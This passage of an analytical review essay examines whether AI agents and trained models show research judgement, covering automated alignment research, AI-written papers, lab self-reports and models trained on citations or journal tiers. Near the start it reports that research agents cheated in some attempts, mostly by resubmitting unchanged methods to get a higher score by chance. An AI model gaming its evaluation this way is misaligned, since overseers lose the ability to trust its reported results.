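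The lack of testing probably hurt the researchers a lot. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. A researcher who saw this might have fixed it with a smaller training step, as the agents could. A comparison of judgement alone would need to set each researcher's idea against an agent's first attempt, or let both sides run the same number of experiments.

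The best human and agent ideas were sometimes similar. For deception, both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would without it. They differed mainly in the details, which repeated testing can improve.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether human direction helps. In 30 runs the agents started from one of the human ideas, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. This suggests that the agents didn't need a researcher to choose the starting point. They may have chosen well themselves, or the starting point may hardly matter after a hundred attempts. The agents could also abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try, and all runs used the same kind of literature survey.

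The agents tended to choose similar methods. For agreement with users' mistaken beliefs, 98% of methods used the well-known approach of training the model on its own better answers. For power seeking, 95% trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Variety did not predict success across the ten behaviours, and the agents switched approach on two of them when another worked better. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a language model judged novel, results on the visible benchmarks were at least as good. In a separate test with simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on agreement with users.

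Trial and error also led some agents to cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. One such rerun reached the top three for its behaviour, but none became the reported method.

*When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic's report on its own use of AI, describes a project on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. If the researchers worked 40 hours each, they had a tenth of the agents' time. By Anthropic's own account, the agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and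 the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

This approach depends on tests that are quick and inexpensive to run. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only when a model works for days, which would make each experiment long and expensive. For such cases they suggest training models to forecast which methods will work. The approach also needs a benchmark, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to check, where people and agents could miss the same systematic errors. Success on measurable behaviours is little evidence that agents can do those tasks well.

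### Papers written by agents

Writing a paper tests more of a researcher's judgement than a benchmark does, because the researcher must decide what to measure and when the evidence is good enough. The best-known early system to produce finished papers is The AI Scientist-v2. In 2025, its developers submitted three of its papers to an ICLR workshop, where reviewers did not know which papers a machine had written. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it as agreed beforehand.

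A single accepted paper is weak evidence of how often a system does good work, because papers are now cheap to produce. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that three coding agents produced papers for about $9 each. Eight of the 39 papers by Claude Code, the best of the three, scored at least 6 on a measure called SAR, and the study treats a score of 6 as the acceptance threshold for ICLR. At that rate, a paper that meets the threshold costs about $44. A developer could generate hundreds of papers and submit the best without disclosing the others.

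Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided this problem by asking experts to grade every paper from the main experiment. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet published, so the agents could not find the answers online. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had thought about the questions for months, reviewed the agents' versions.

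An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of two research questions for six days, with $3,000 for its own reasoning and further money for computing. The first question was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled through changes to its weights. The second was how to detect, without knowing the right answers, that a model for tables of data has become less accurate on new data.

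The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personality traits got a 2 and the one on tables got a 1. The reviewer of the tables paper objected most to a conclusion the evidence could not support. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked better than existing methods, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer called this a "proof by example". He also thought the detector the paper recommended instead was essentially a copy of earlier work.

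The paper on personality traits used five traits that the agent seemed to have picked by hand, and the results no longer held when it extended the analysis to ten. It measured a trait mainly by counting words from a list, which may greatly overstate how well the method controls personality if training on cheerful text makes a model use cheerful words. The reviewer also couldn't see what the method was good for, since the paper found no advantage over a rival method with the same capacity.

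### Errors of judgement and other errors

Both reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents also did all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. They went wrong mostly in deciding what to do next.

The agents gave up promising ideas on weak evidence. Within 14 hours, the agent working on tables had used small tests to reject all six approaches it considered, with more than 100 hours left. The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Because the agents tried their most ambitious ideas first, they also rejected those ideas first, based on weak tests.

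They also responded poorly to criticism. The agents sent their drafts to automated reviewers, which found many of the faults that the experts later found. The agents' own reviewing model never recommended acceptance. But the agents treated serious and minor faults alike, and mostly added caveats or narrowed their claims when they needed a better experiment. Both finished with more than half of their reasoning budget unspent. (The automated reviews may not show good judgement either. With only two papers, both bad, a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right each time.)

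Other failures had little to do with research taste. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which was grounds for rejection without review, and the reviewers found the writing hard to follow. The agents also forgot explicit instructions during the long runs. A software bug forced 14 restarts on one paper and five on the other, but both failed in much the same way.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. Like the first agents, this one produced no new method and ran experiments that were too small. Unlike them, it spent all $3,000 of its budget in just over two days, leaving little for the paper. It also used a real dataset in which the data had changed over time or between places, whereas the first agents had relied mostly on artificial changes.

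The study covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an agent had written the papers. The reviewers were also co-authors of the study and may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which they disclose as a possible bias. The design required a paper, so an agent could not simply report that it had no good result. Nobody gave human researchers the same question with six days and $3,000, so we can't tell how many would have produced an acceptable paper. The low scores still count against the agents' judgement, because the main objections concerned the choice of data and the conclusions rather than the number of experiments.

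### Claude's next step and the researcher's

Anthropic used records of its own research sessions to compare next steps proposed by Claude models with those its researchers chose. The sessions ran from January to March 2026, and in them researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher pursued a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed several Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

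Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is not like-for-like, because it deliberately chose moments when the researcher could have done better. When it repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's choice had been strong, the models' proposals won only about 20% of the time. All the figures are self-reported.

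If the 20% applies to Mythos Preview, more than about two thirds of researchers' decisions would have to be like the weak ones for the model to win at least half of all comparisons. Anthropic doesn't say how common such decisions are, so the study can't show whether Claude or its researchers choose better overall.

The judge also had information about what happened after the researcher's choice, but nobody had tried the model's proposal. This favours the model when the researcher took a detour, because the judge is comparing a known disappointment with something that might have worked, and it favours the researcher when the choice was strong. A Claude judge may also give higher ratings to proposals written the way Claude writes.

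The trend across models is better evidence, since all of them faced the same moments and the same kind of judge. But the 13-point rise is only about two standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent. It also concerns the next step in an investigation, after a person had already chosen what to investigate.

### Who sets the direction

Anthropic says that people are still better than AI at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends, but argues that AI could greatly speed up research even if this never changes. In its view, most progress in AI is incremental (researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it), and agents already do much of that work. A few people with good taste could then direct far more experiments than before. The argument is plausible where tests need few resources and success is easy to measure. The projects that Kirgis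 and colleagues studied suggest that it is weaker where the agent must decide what counts as success.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. The company says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August 2026, its research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for each day of human work. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

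These figures are also self-reported, and an automated classifier decided whether the agents' tasks had succeeded. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A success rate for such tasks therefore partly reflects the judgement of the people who stepped in.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. High-level planning, such as deciding what to work on, grew between January and August but remained a minimal share of the total. This share is a poor measure of planning's influence, because a decision that determines a month's work may take one paragraph, while the code that follows takes thousands of lines.

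According to Kanke, a 2026 risk assessment by METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, found no evidence that any of four leading laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. An agent could still influence an agenda informally, for example when a researcher asks it which of three projects looks best. The finding also doesn't show that agents would choose badly, since a laboratory may want people to control its budget even if agents give good advice.

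## Models trained on records of human research judgement

Few of the models described so far were trained to judge research, although fine-tuning on measured results helped some of them predict which method would win. In 2026, several groups trained models on records of how people choose and reward research: citations, journal decisions, the history of a project's code, and the papers a field later published. The trained models became better at predicting these records, but it is harder to establish whether they also became better at choosing research.

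### A judge trained on citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Jingqi Tong and colleagues trained language models to predict which of two papers has more citations. They took 2.1 million papers published through 2024 and paired those from the same narrow field and about the same time. They kept a pair if the more cited paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own total. For example, a pair with 20 and 12 citations would qualify, but one with 40 and 30 would not. This gave 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

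The judge reads two titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning and picks a paper. During training, it makes several attempts at each pair. An attempt scores 1 if it picks the more cited paper and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes an attempt more or less likely according to how far its score is above or below the average for that pair, in standard deviations. If six of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.75, so each right attempt counts as +0.58 and each wrong one as −1.73. If every attempt is right, every score equals the average, so the judge learns nothing from that pair.

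The table gives order-swapped scores for four of the models. The main test has 1,000 pairs of papers, and in each pair one paper has at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more. The last two columns cover 904 pairs of papers from 2025, later than any of the training papers.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on all fields | Trained on computer science only | Untrained, 2025 papers | Trained on all fields, 2025 papers |
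|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.3% | 61.9% | 55.2% | 23.3% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.1% | 77.3% | 68.9% | 64.7% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.7% | 82.7% | 76.4% | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.5% | 81.5% | 81.8% | 59.3% | 73.9% |

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without special training. Tong and colleagues report that their best judge surpasses it, but the lead of 1.1 points is about one standard error. Still, training raised a small open model to about the same score as a leading one.

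Some of the improvement comes from consistency, which alone can bring an order-swapped score to 50%, so most of the smallest model's rise from 5.3% to 61.9% is not evidence of judgement. Consistency may also explain part of the transfer between fields, because ignoring the order of the papers helps in every field. Training on computer science alone raised Qwen3-30B's score in physics from 64.4% to 70.9%, while training on all fields raised it to 81.2%. Qwen2.5-32B lost nothing when it trained on computer science alone.

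The results for 2025 papers also need careful interpretation. Qwen2.5-32B did worse on them than on the main test, while Qwen3-30B did equally well on both. Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024 and this version of Qwen3 in July 2025, so the newer model may have known which topics were becoming popular. It can't simply have memorised the papers, because the improvement remained on papers published after each model's release. The 2025 papers had only about 7 to 19 months to collect citations before Tong and colleagues counted them. They define impact by the citations a paper can expect over all future years, but this test measures only early attention.

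### From judge to idea generator

A trained judge can supply the rewards for training a second model to generate ideas. The generator is given the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes several follow-up ideas, each as a title and abstract. The judge compares every idea with every other. With eight ideas, each is compared seven times, and an idea that wins five comparisons gets a reward of 5/7. Training then makes the generator more likely to produce ideas with above-average rewards. Nobody has to define a good idea or rate the generated ones, but the generator can learn only the judge's preferences.

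Tong and colleagues used the Qwen3-4B judge to train generators on 4,000 papers from January to July 2025. They compared each generator with the same model before training, using 200 other papers from those months and 200 from later in the year. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro voted on which idea had the higher potential impact.

The larger generator won 81.5% of comparisons on the first set of papers and 83.0% on the second. The generator still won 73.0% and 70.5% when the judge that supplied its rewards had no citation training. An unchanged generator would win about half, so most of the improvement didn't depend on citations. Training with almost any competent judge may help a generator write ideas that other language models like.

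The generator also competed against the three models that did the voting. On the first set of papers, it won 54.2% of these comparisons on average, up from 30.3% before training. It beat GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 but lost to Gemini 3 Pro. Each of the three voted on its own ideas in some comparisons, which could have biased the result against the generator.

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that no experts rated the ideas and nobody carried them out. This is a serious gap because the ratings of AI ideas in the trial by Si and colleagues fell considerably once researchers had carried them out. The judge also learned from abstracts that usually report results, so the generator, which has no results to report, may have learned to make bigger claims about what its ideas would achieve.

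### Predicting citations without training

*TastyBench*, an early research update, tests whether ordinary models can predict citations. Its developers measure citation velocity, which is about how many citations a paper gains per month, calculated as the slope of the straight line that best fits its total citations over time. They searched for papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, with at least 20 citations each, and kept the 38 that proposed better algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning. A language model reduced each abstract to its core idea, leaving out the results. The model under test then compared these ideas two at a time and chose between them, and the developers correlated the resulting ranking with the ranking by citation velocity.

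Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly. It made no difference whether the instructions asked which project a researcher should pursue or which would gain citations faster. The developers made longer summaries of the methods for 25 of the papers, but these didn't help much. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 only when it could read each paper's introduction and methods, which often discuss the results.

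These models did far worse than GPT-5.4 did in the test by Tong and colleagues, but TastyBench is a much harder task. Tong and colleagues left the results in the abstracts and compared papers whose citation counts were far apart. TastyBench removes the results and ranks papers on one subject, all of which had already attracted some attention. This is closer to a laboratory's real choice between similar plans.

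The developers conclude that leading models don't have superhuman research taste. But no people took the test, so we don't know what score would be ordinary for a person, let alone superhuman. The sample also has only 38 papers, few enough that an unrelated ranking would have a correlation above 0.2 or below -0.2 more than one time in five.

### The case for and against citations

Two experts judging the same proposal often disagree, but a citation count pools many opinions, because each citation records a researcher's decision that a paper was worth mentioning. TastyBench also argues that citation velocity shows how much a paper helped other researchers, because a method that many groups can reuse gathers citations quickly.

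However, researchers can cite only papers they have noticed. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations depend on the journal's prestige and on who knows the authors, and that they aren't yet available when someone is deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing. A routine paper on a popular topic can also gather more citations than a major advance on a neglected one, and some important papers go almost unread for years.

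Pairing papers by field and date removes the most obvious of these effects. Tong and colleagues also tested their judges on 541 pairs in which the same computer scientist was linked to both papers, and on 245 pairs with closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points, so one author's fame can't fully explain the gain. But authors' fame still affects the labels, so if famous laboratories favour certain topics, a judge can learn to favour those topics without ever seeing the authors' names.

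Tests on other measures of reception are hard to interpret for the same reason. Training on citations raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy at predicting which of two papers had higher conference review scores from 76.8% to 88.5%, although most pairs contained one highly rated paper and one very poorly rated one. It also raised accuracy at predicting online attention, such as news coverage and social media posts, from 78.1% to 86.3%. Tong and colleagues take these gains as evidence of general scientific judgement, but the model could equally have learned what gets noticed. *MIRAI* (2026) cites earlier work that separated highly cited papers from the rest with 80% accuracy using only titles and abstracts, and the same two explanations apply to that result.

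Better labels than raw citation counts may be possible, since a raw count treats a passing mention like a citation of the work on which a whole paper depends. *Crystal* (Collison, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) uses a language model to rank all the works that a paper cites by their impact on it. In a case study, these rankings agreed closely with awards for papers that had proved important over time. *SciImpact* (2026) has separate tests for citations, awards, patents, media coverage, and the use of code, datasets and models. These could show whether a judge has learned about usefulness or only about attention.

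### Journal decisions in the social sciences

Gong, Li and Zhou used journal decisions as the label instead. They sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited", and gave each article the tier of its journal. A fixed procedure reduced every article to a short pitch containing the research question and theoretical framing, without the methods, results, authors or journal. They fine-tuned models to predict an article's tier from its pitch. Each field had about 2,100 to 5,600 training pitches, and the test articles all appeared after June 2025.

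They studied management research most closely, using a test of 120 pitches, 30 from each tier. The human judges were 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and 174 junior researchers. The majority votes in the table exclude ties.

| Who sorted the pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% |
| 11 leading models, average | 31.1% |
| Junior researchers, individual average | 31.7% |
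| Experts, individual average | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, best of the 11 | 38.8% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Experts, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Model fine-tuned on articles from 2015–2020 | 46.7% |
| Four models fine-tuned on recent articles | 55.0%–59.2% |

The best fine-tuned model, Qwen3-4B, beat the experts' majority vote by 17.6 points. The model had seen 4,479 labeled examples, while each majority vote came from only about three experts, who had seen none. The experts also agreed moderately on the order of the pitches but hardly at all on where one tier ended and the next began, and a test that requires the exact tier penalises that disagreement heavily.

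The same problem explains much of why the leading models did poorly. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches into a single tier, and six of the 11 models never used the lowest tier. When asked to pick the better of two pitches, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time, GPT-4.1 76.0%, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 84.3%. Models without fine-tuning could therefore already rank pitches fairly well. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on these pairs by about eight points, a much smaller gain than the scores for exact tiers suggest.

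Results in the other fields ranged from 55.0% for the best model in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. The fine-tuned models were more accurate when their confidence was higher, averaging 94.6% across the eight fields on the tenth of pitches where they were most confident. Gong, Li and Zhou suggest using the models to sort clear cases and leaving the uncertain ones to human reviewers.

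Their label avoids the long wait for citations, but it still reflects prestige, because a journal's tier is a measure of it. In seven of the eight fields, they also checked the tiers against citation statistics. The editors had seen the finished article, so an article with a good question but poor data could end up in a low tier.

A model could also do well by recognising which journal usually publishes a topic. Gong, Li and Zhou argue that if such cues were enough, models without fine-tuning would succeed too. But those models have not learned how the study sorted journals into tiers, and fine-tuning can teach a model to link topics to tiers. Testing the models on journals left out of training would help settle this.

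The transfer results suggest that much of what the models learned is specific to one field. After fine-tuning on management, GPT-4.1 averaged 37.9% in the other seven fields and Qwen3-4B averaged 32.4%, compared with about 32% for leading models without fine-tuning. When the researchers shortened the management pitches, GPT-4.1 fell from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. GPT-4.1-nano must have relied heavily on the format or wording of the full pitches.

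A model trained to reason before choosing a tier reached only 40.3% accuracy. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues also found that reasoning lowered accuracy when they trained a model on published results. Tong and colleagues succeeded with reasoning, but they compared their judges with untrained models, not with models trained to answer directly.

### Learning from a project's successive decisions

A published paper leaves out most of the decisions that led to it. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) recovers some of them from Git, software that records changes to a project's code. The team searched about 15,000 NeurIPS conference papers and found 599 (4%) with a detailed enough history. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to group the changes into 13,271 decisions, such as adding a dataset or replacing part of a method. The researchers who made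 these decisions later replaced or abandoned about 24% of them.

The task is to predict a project's next decision from its first one, two or three decisions. A language-model judge compares the prediction with the actual decision, giving up to two points for matching the part of the project and up to two for matching the kind of action. The judge ignores details, so increasing a setting to 16 counts the same as increasing it to 32.

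Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made predictions for 134 projects, with different kinds of help taken from 19 other projects. In most cases the help was advice written by Opus 5. The table averages the scores over the three lengths of history.

| Help from other projects | Score out of 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.33 |
| Advice based on the finished papers | 1.33 |
| Advice based on the decisions in shuffled order | 1.35 |
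| The two most similar projects as examples | 1.44 |
| Advice based on the decisions in their real order | 1.62 |

Advice from the real sequence of decisions brought a modest improvement of 0.29 points out of four, while advice from finished papers brought none on average. This is good evidence that the sequence contains information the papers lack.

Xuchen Gong and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to reproduce the next decision word for word. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for matching the decision's part and action, which raised its score from 1.20 to 1.51.

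In both stages, the right answer is whatever the researchers did next, even if they abandoned it a week later, so neither stage rewards good decisions as such. The dataset marks abandoned decisions, so a developer could train a model to avoid them. But this could also teach the model to avoid useful experiments, since one that rules out a promising idea may have been worth running. The code history also omits ideas that researchers rejected before writing any code, and they may use the most taste at that point.

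### Proposals aligned with future papers

In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write proposals that resemble later research. For each of 2,823 machine learning papers from 2024, they had a language model state the research question, list up to five earlier papers that had probably inspired the work, and write a proposal that someone might have written beforehand. They then trained small models to write the proposal from the question and the earlier papers, with reasoning about the gap in the literature, the method and the experiments.

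A search program finds the ten papers from 2025 most similar to a new proposal, and GPT-4.1-mini rates how closely each one matches it. The proposal's score is the highest of these ratings. Training raised Qwen2.5-14B's average score from 63.0 to 69.7 out of 100. The untrained model scored 62.6 when given only the question, so the inspiring papers helped it little until training taught it to use them. Each question came from a paper published in 2025, so the model never had to choose a problem.

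Graduate students compared 60 of the trained model's proposals with proposals derived from published papers. Each side won 25 times, with ten ties. The students also preferred the trained model's proposals to the untrained model's. Heng Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent carry out two high-scoring proposals, with a little human help. One improved accuracy on mathematics problems by 4.17%, and the other, a way of merging models, also improved results. These two successes are encouraging, but they can't show that a high score predicts success, because there were no low-scoring proposals for comparison.

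Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the score favours mainstream research. Experts had rated the Stanford idea generator's ideas as more novel than researchers' own, but an adapted version scored only 55.3 with the same Qwen model, below the 63.0 from simply asking for a proposal. The generator has a different purpose, so its low score doesn't mean its proposals are bad, but it illustrates how an objective based on later papers can penalise unusual ideas.

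### What each record can teach

A model trained on records of researchers' choices learns what researchers tend to choose. It can still judge better than the average researcher, because individual mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose 25 researchers choose between two experiments, and each has an independent 60% chance of picking the better one. The majority will be right about 85% of the time, and a model that learned to predict the majority would be too. But mistakes that researchers share, for example because they all read the same mistaken paper, do not cancel out, and the model learns those as well.

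In the textbook example, a model trained on the senior researchers' preferences would advise against sorting, even if the earlier attempts those researchers remembered had failed for reasons that no longer apply. Training it on more records of the same kind would only make it more confident in that advice.

A model trained on records of reception learns what a community rewards. A researcher who wants a paper to be read can use the model's judgements directly, but they indicate whether an idea is true or useful only to the extent that the community rewards truth and usefulness. Journal decisions are partly records of choices and partly records of reception, since editors choose what to print, but only after the work is finished. Gong, Li and Zhou warn that their models may inherit a preference for incremental work and dominant theories. If many laboratories used the same model to judge ideas,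 later models would be trained on the resulting papers, and the preference could grow stronger.

Measured results can contradict what everyone believed, which the other records rarely do. But a model trained on them can learn only what was measured. Results don't show, for example, which of two successful experiments answered the more important question, and people's choices and their later use of the work may be the only records that do. Results are also noisy. Pan and colleagues define good taste as choosing the direction with the higher expected outcome, but in an actual run the worse direction sometimes does better by luck.

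### Testing judgement on unfamiliar problems

Papers from a later year or a neighbouring field are a useful first test, but they still resemble the training data because they are finished and published, and the same community habits affect their labels. A harder test would give a trained judge, with no further training, untested proposals on a problem absent from its training data. Researchers would then carry out proposals that it ranked low as well as high. The people running the experiments and assessing the results shouldn't know the rankings.

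The trained judge would have to beat its own untrained version, since the untrained models in these studies could already do part of the task. It should also beat simple rules, such as picking the more popular topic or the longer proposal. Cases where the judge disagrees with experts or with current fashion would be the most informative. If it were right in most of these, it would have learned more than its community's preferences.

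Such a test is affordable in some fields. With about 200 independent pairs, or 400 projects, it would have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between 60% accuracy and the 50% expected from guessing. Those projects would cost about $1.1 million at the Stanford execution trial's rate of roughly $2,800 each, or about $51,000 at the $127 that Amazon's researchers gave for a typical machine learning experiment. The cheaper version could show whether a judge recognises methods that work on a new problem. To find out whether it can recognise problems worth working on, researchers would also have to follow the finished projects for several years and record who used the results and for what.
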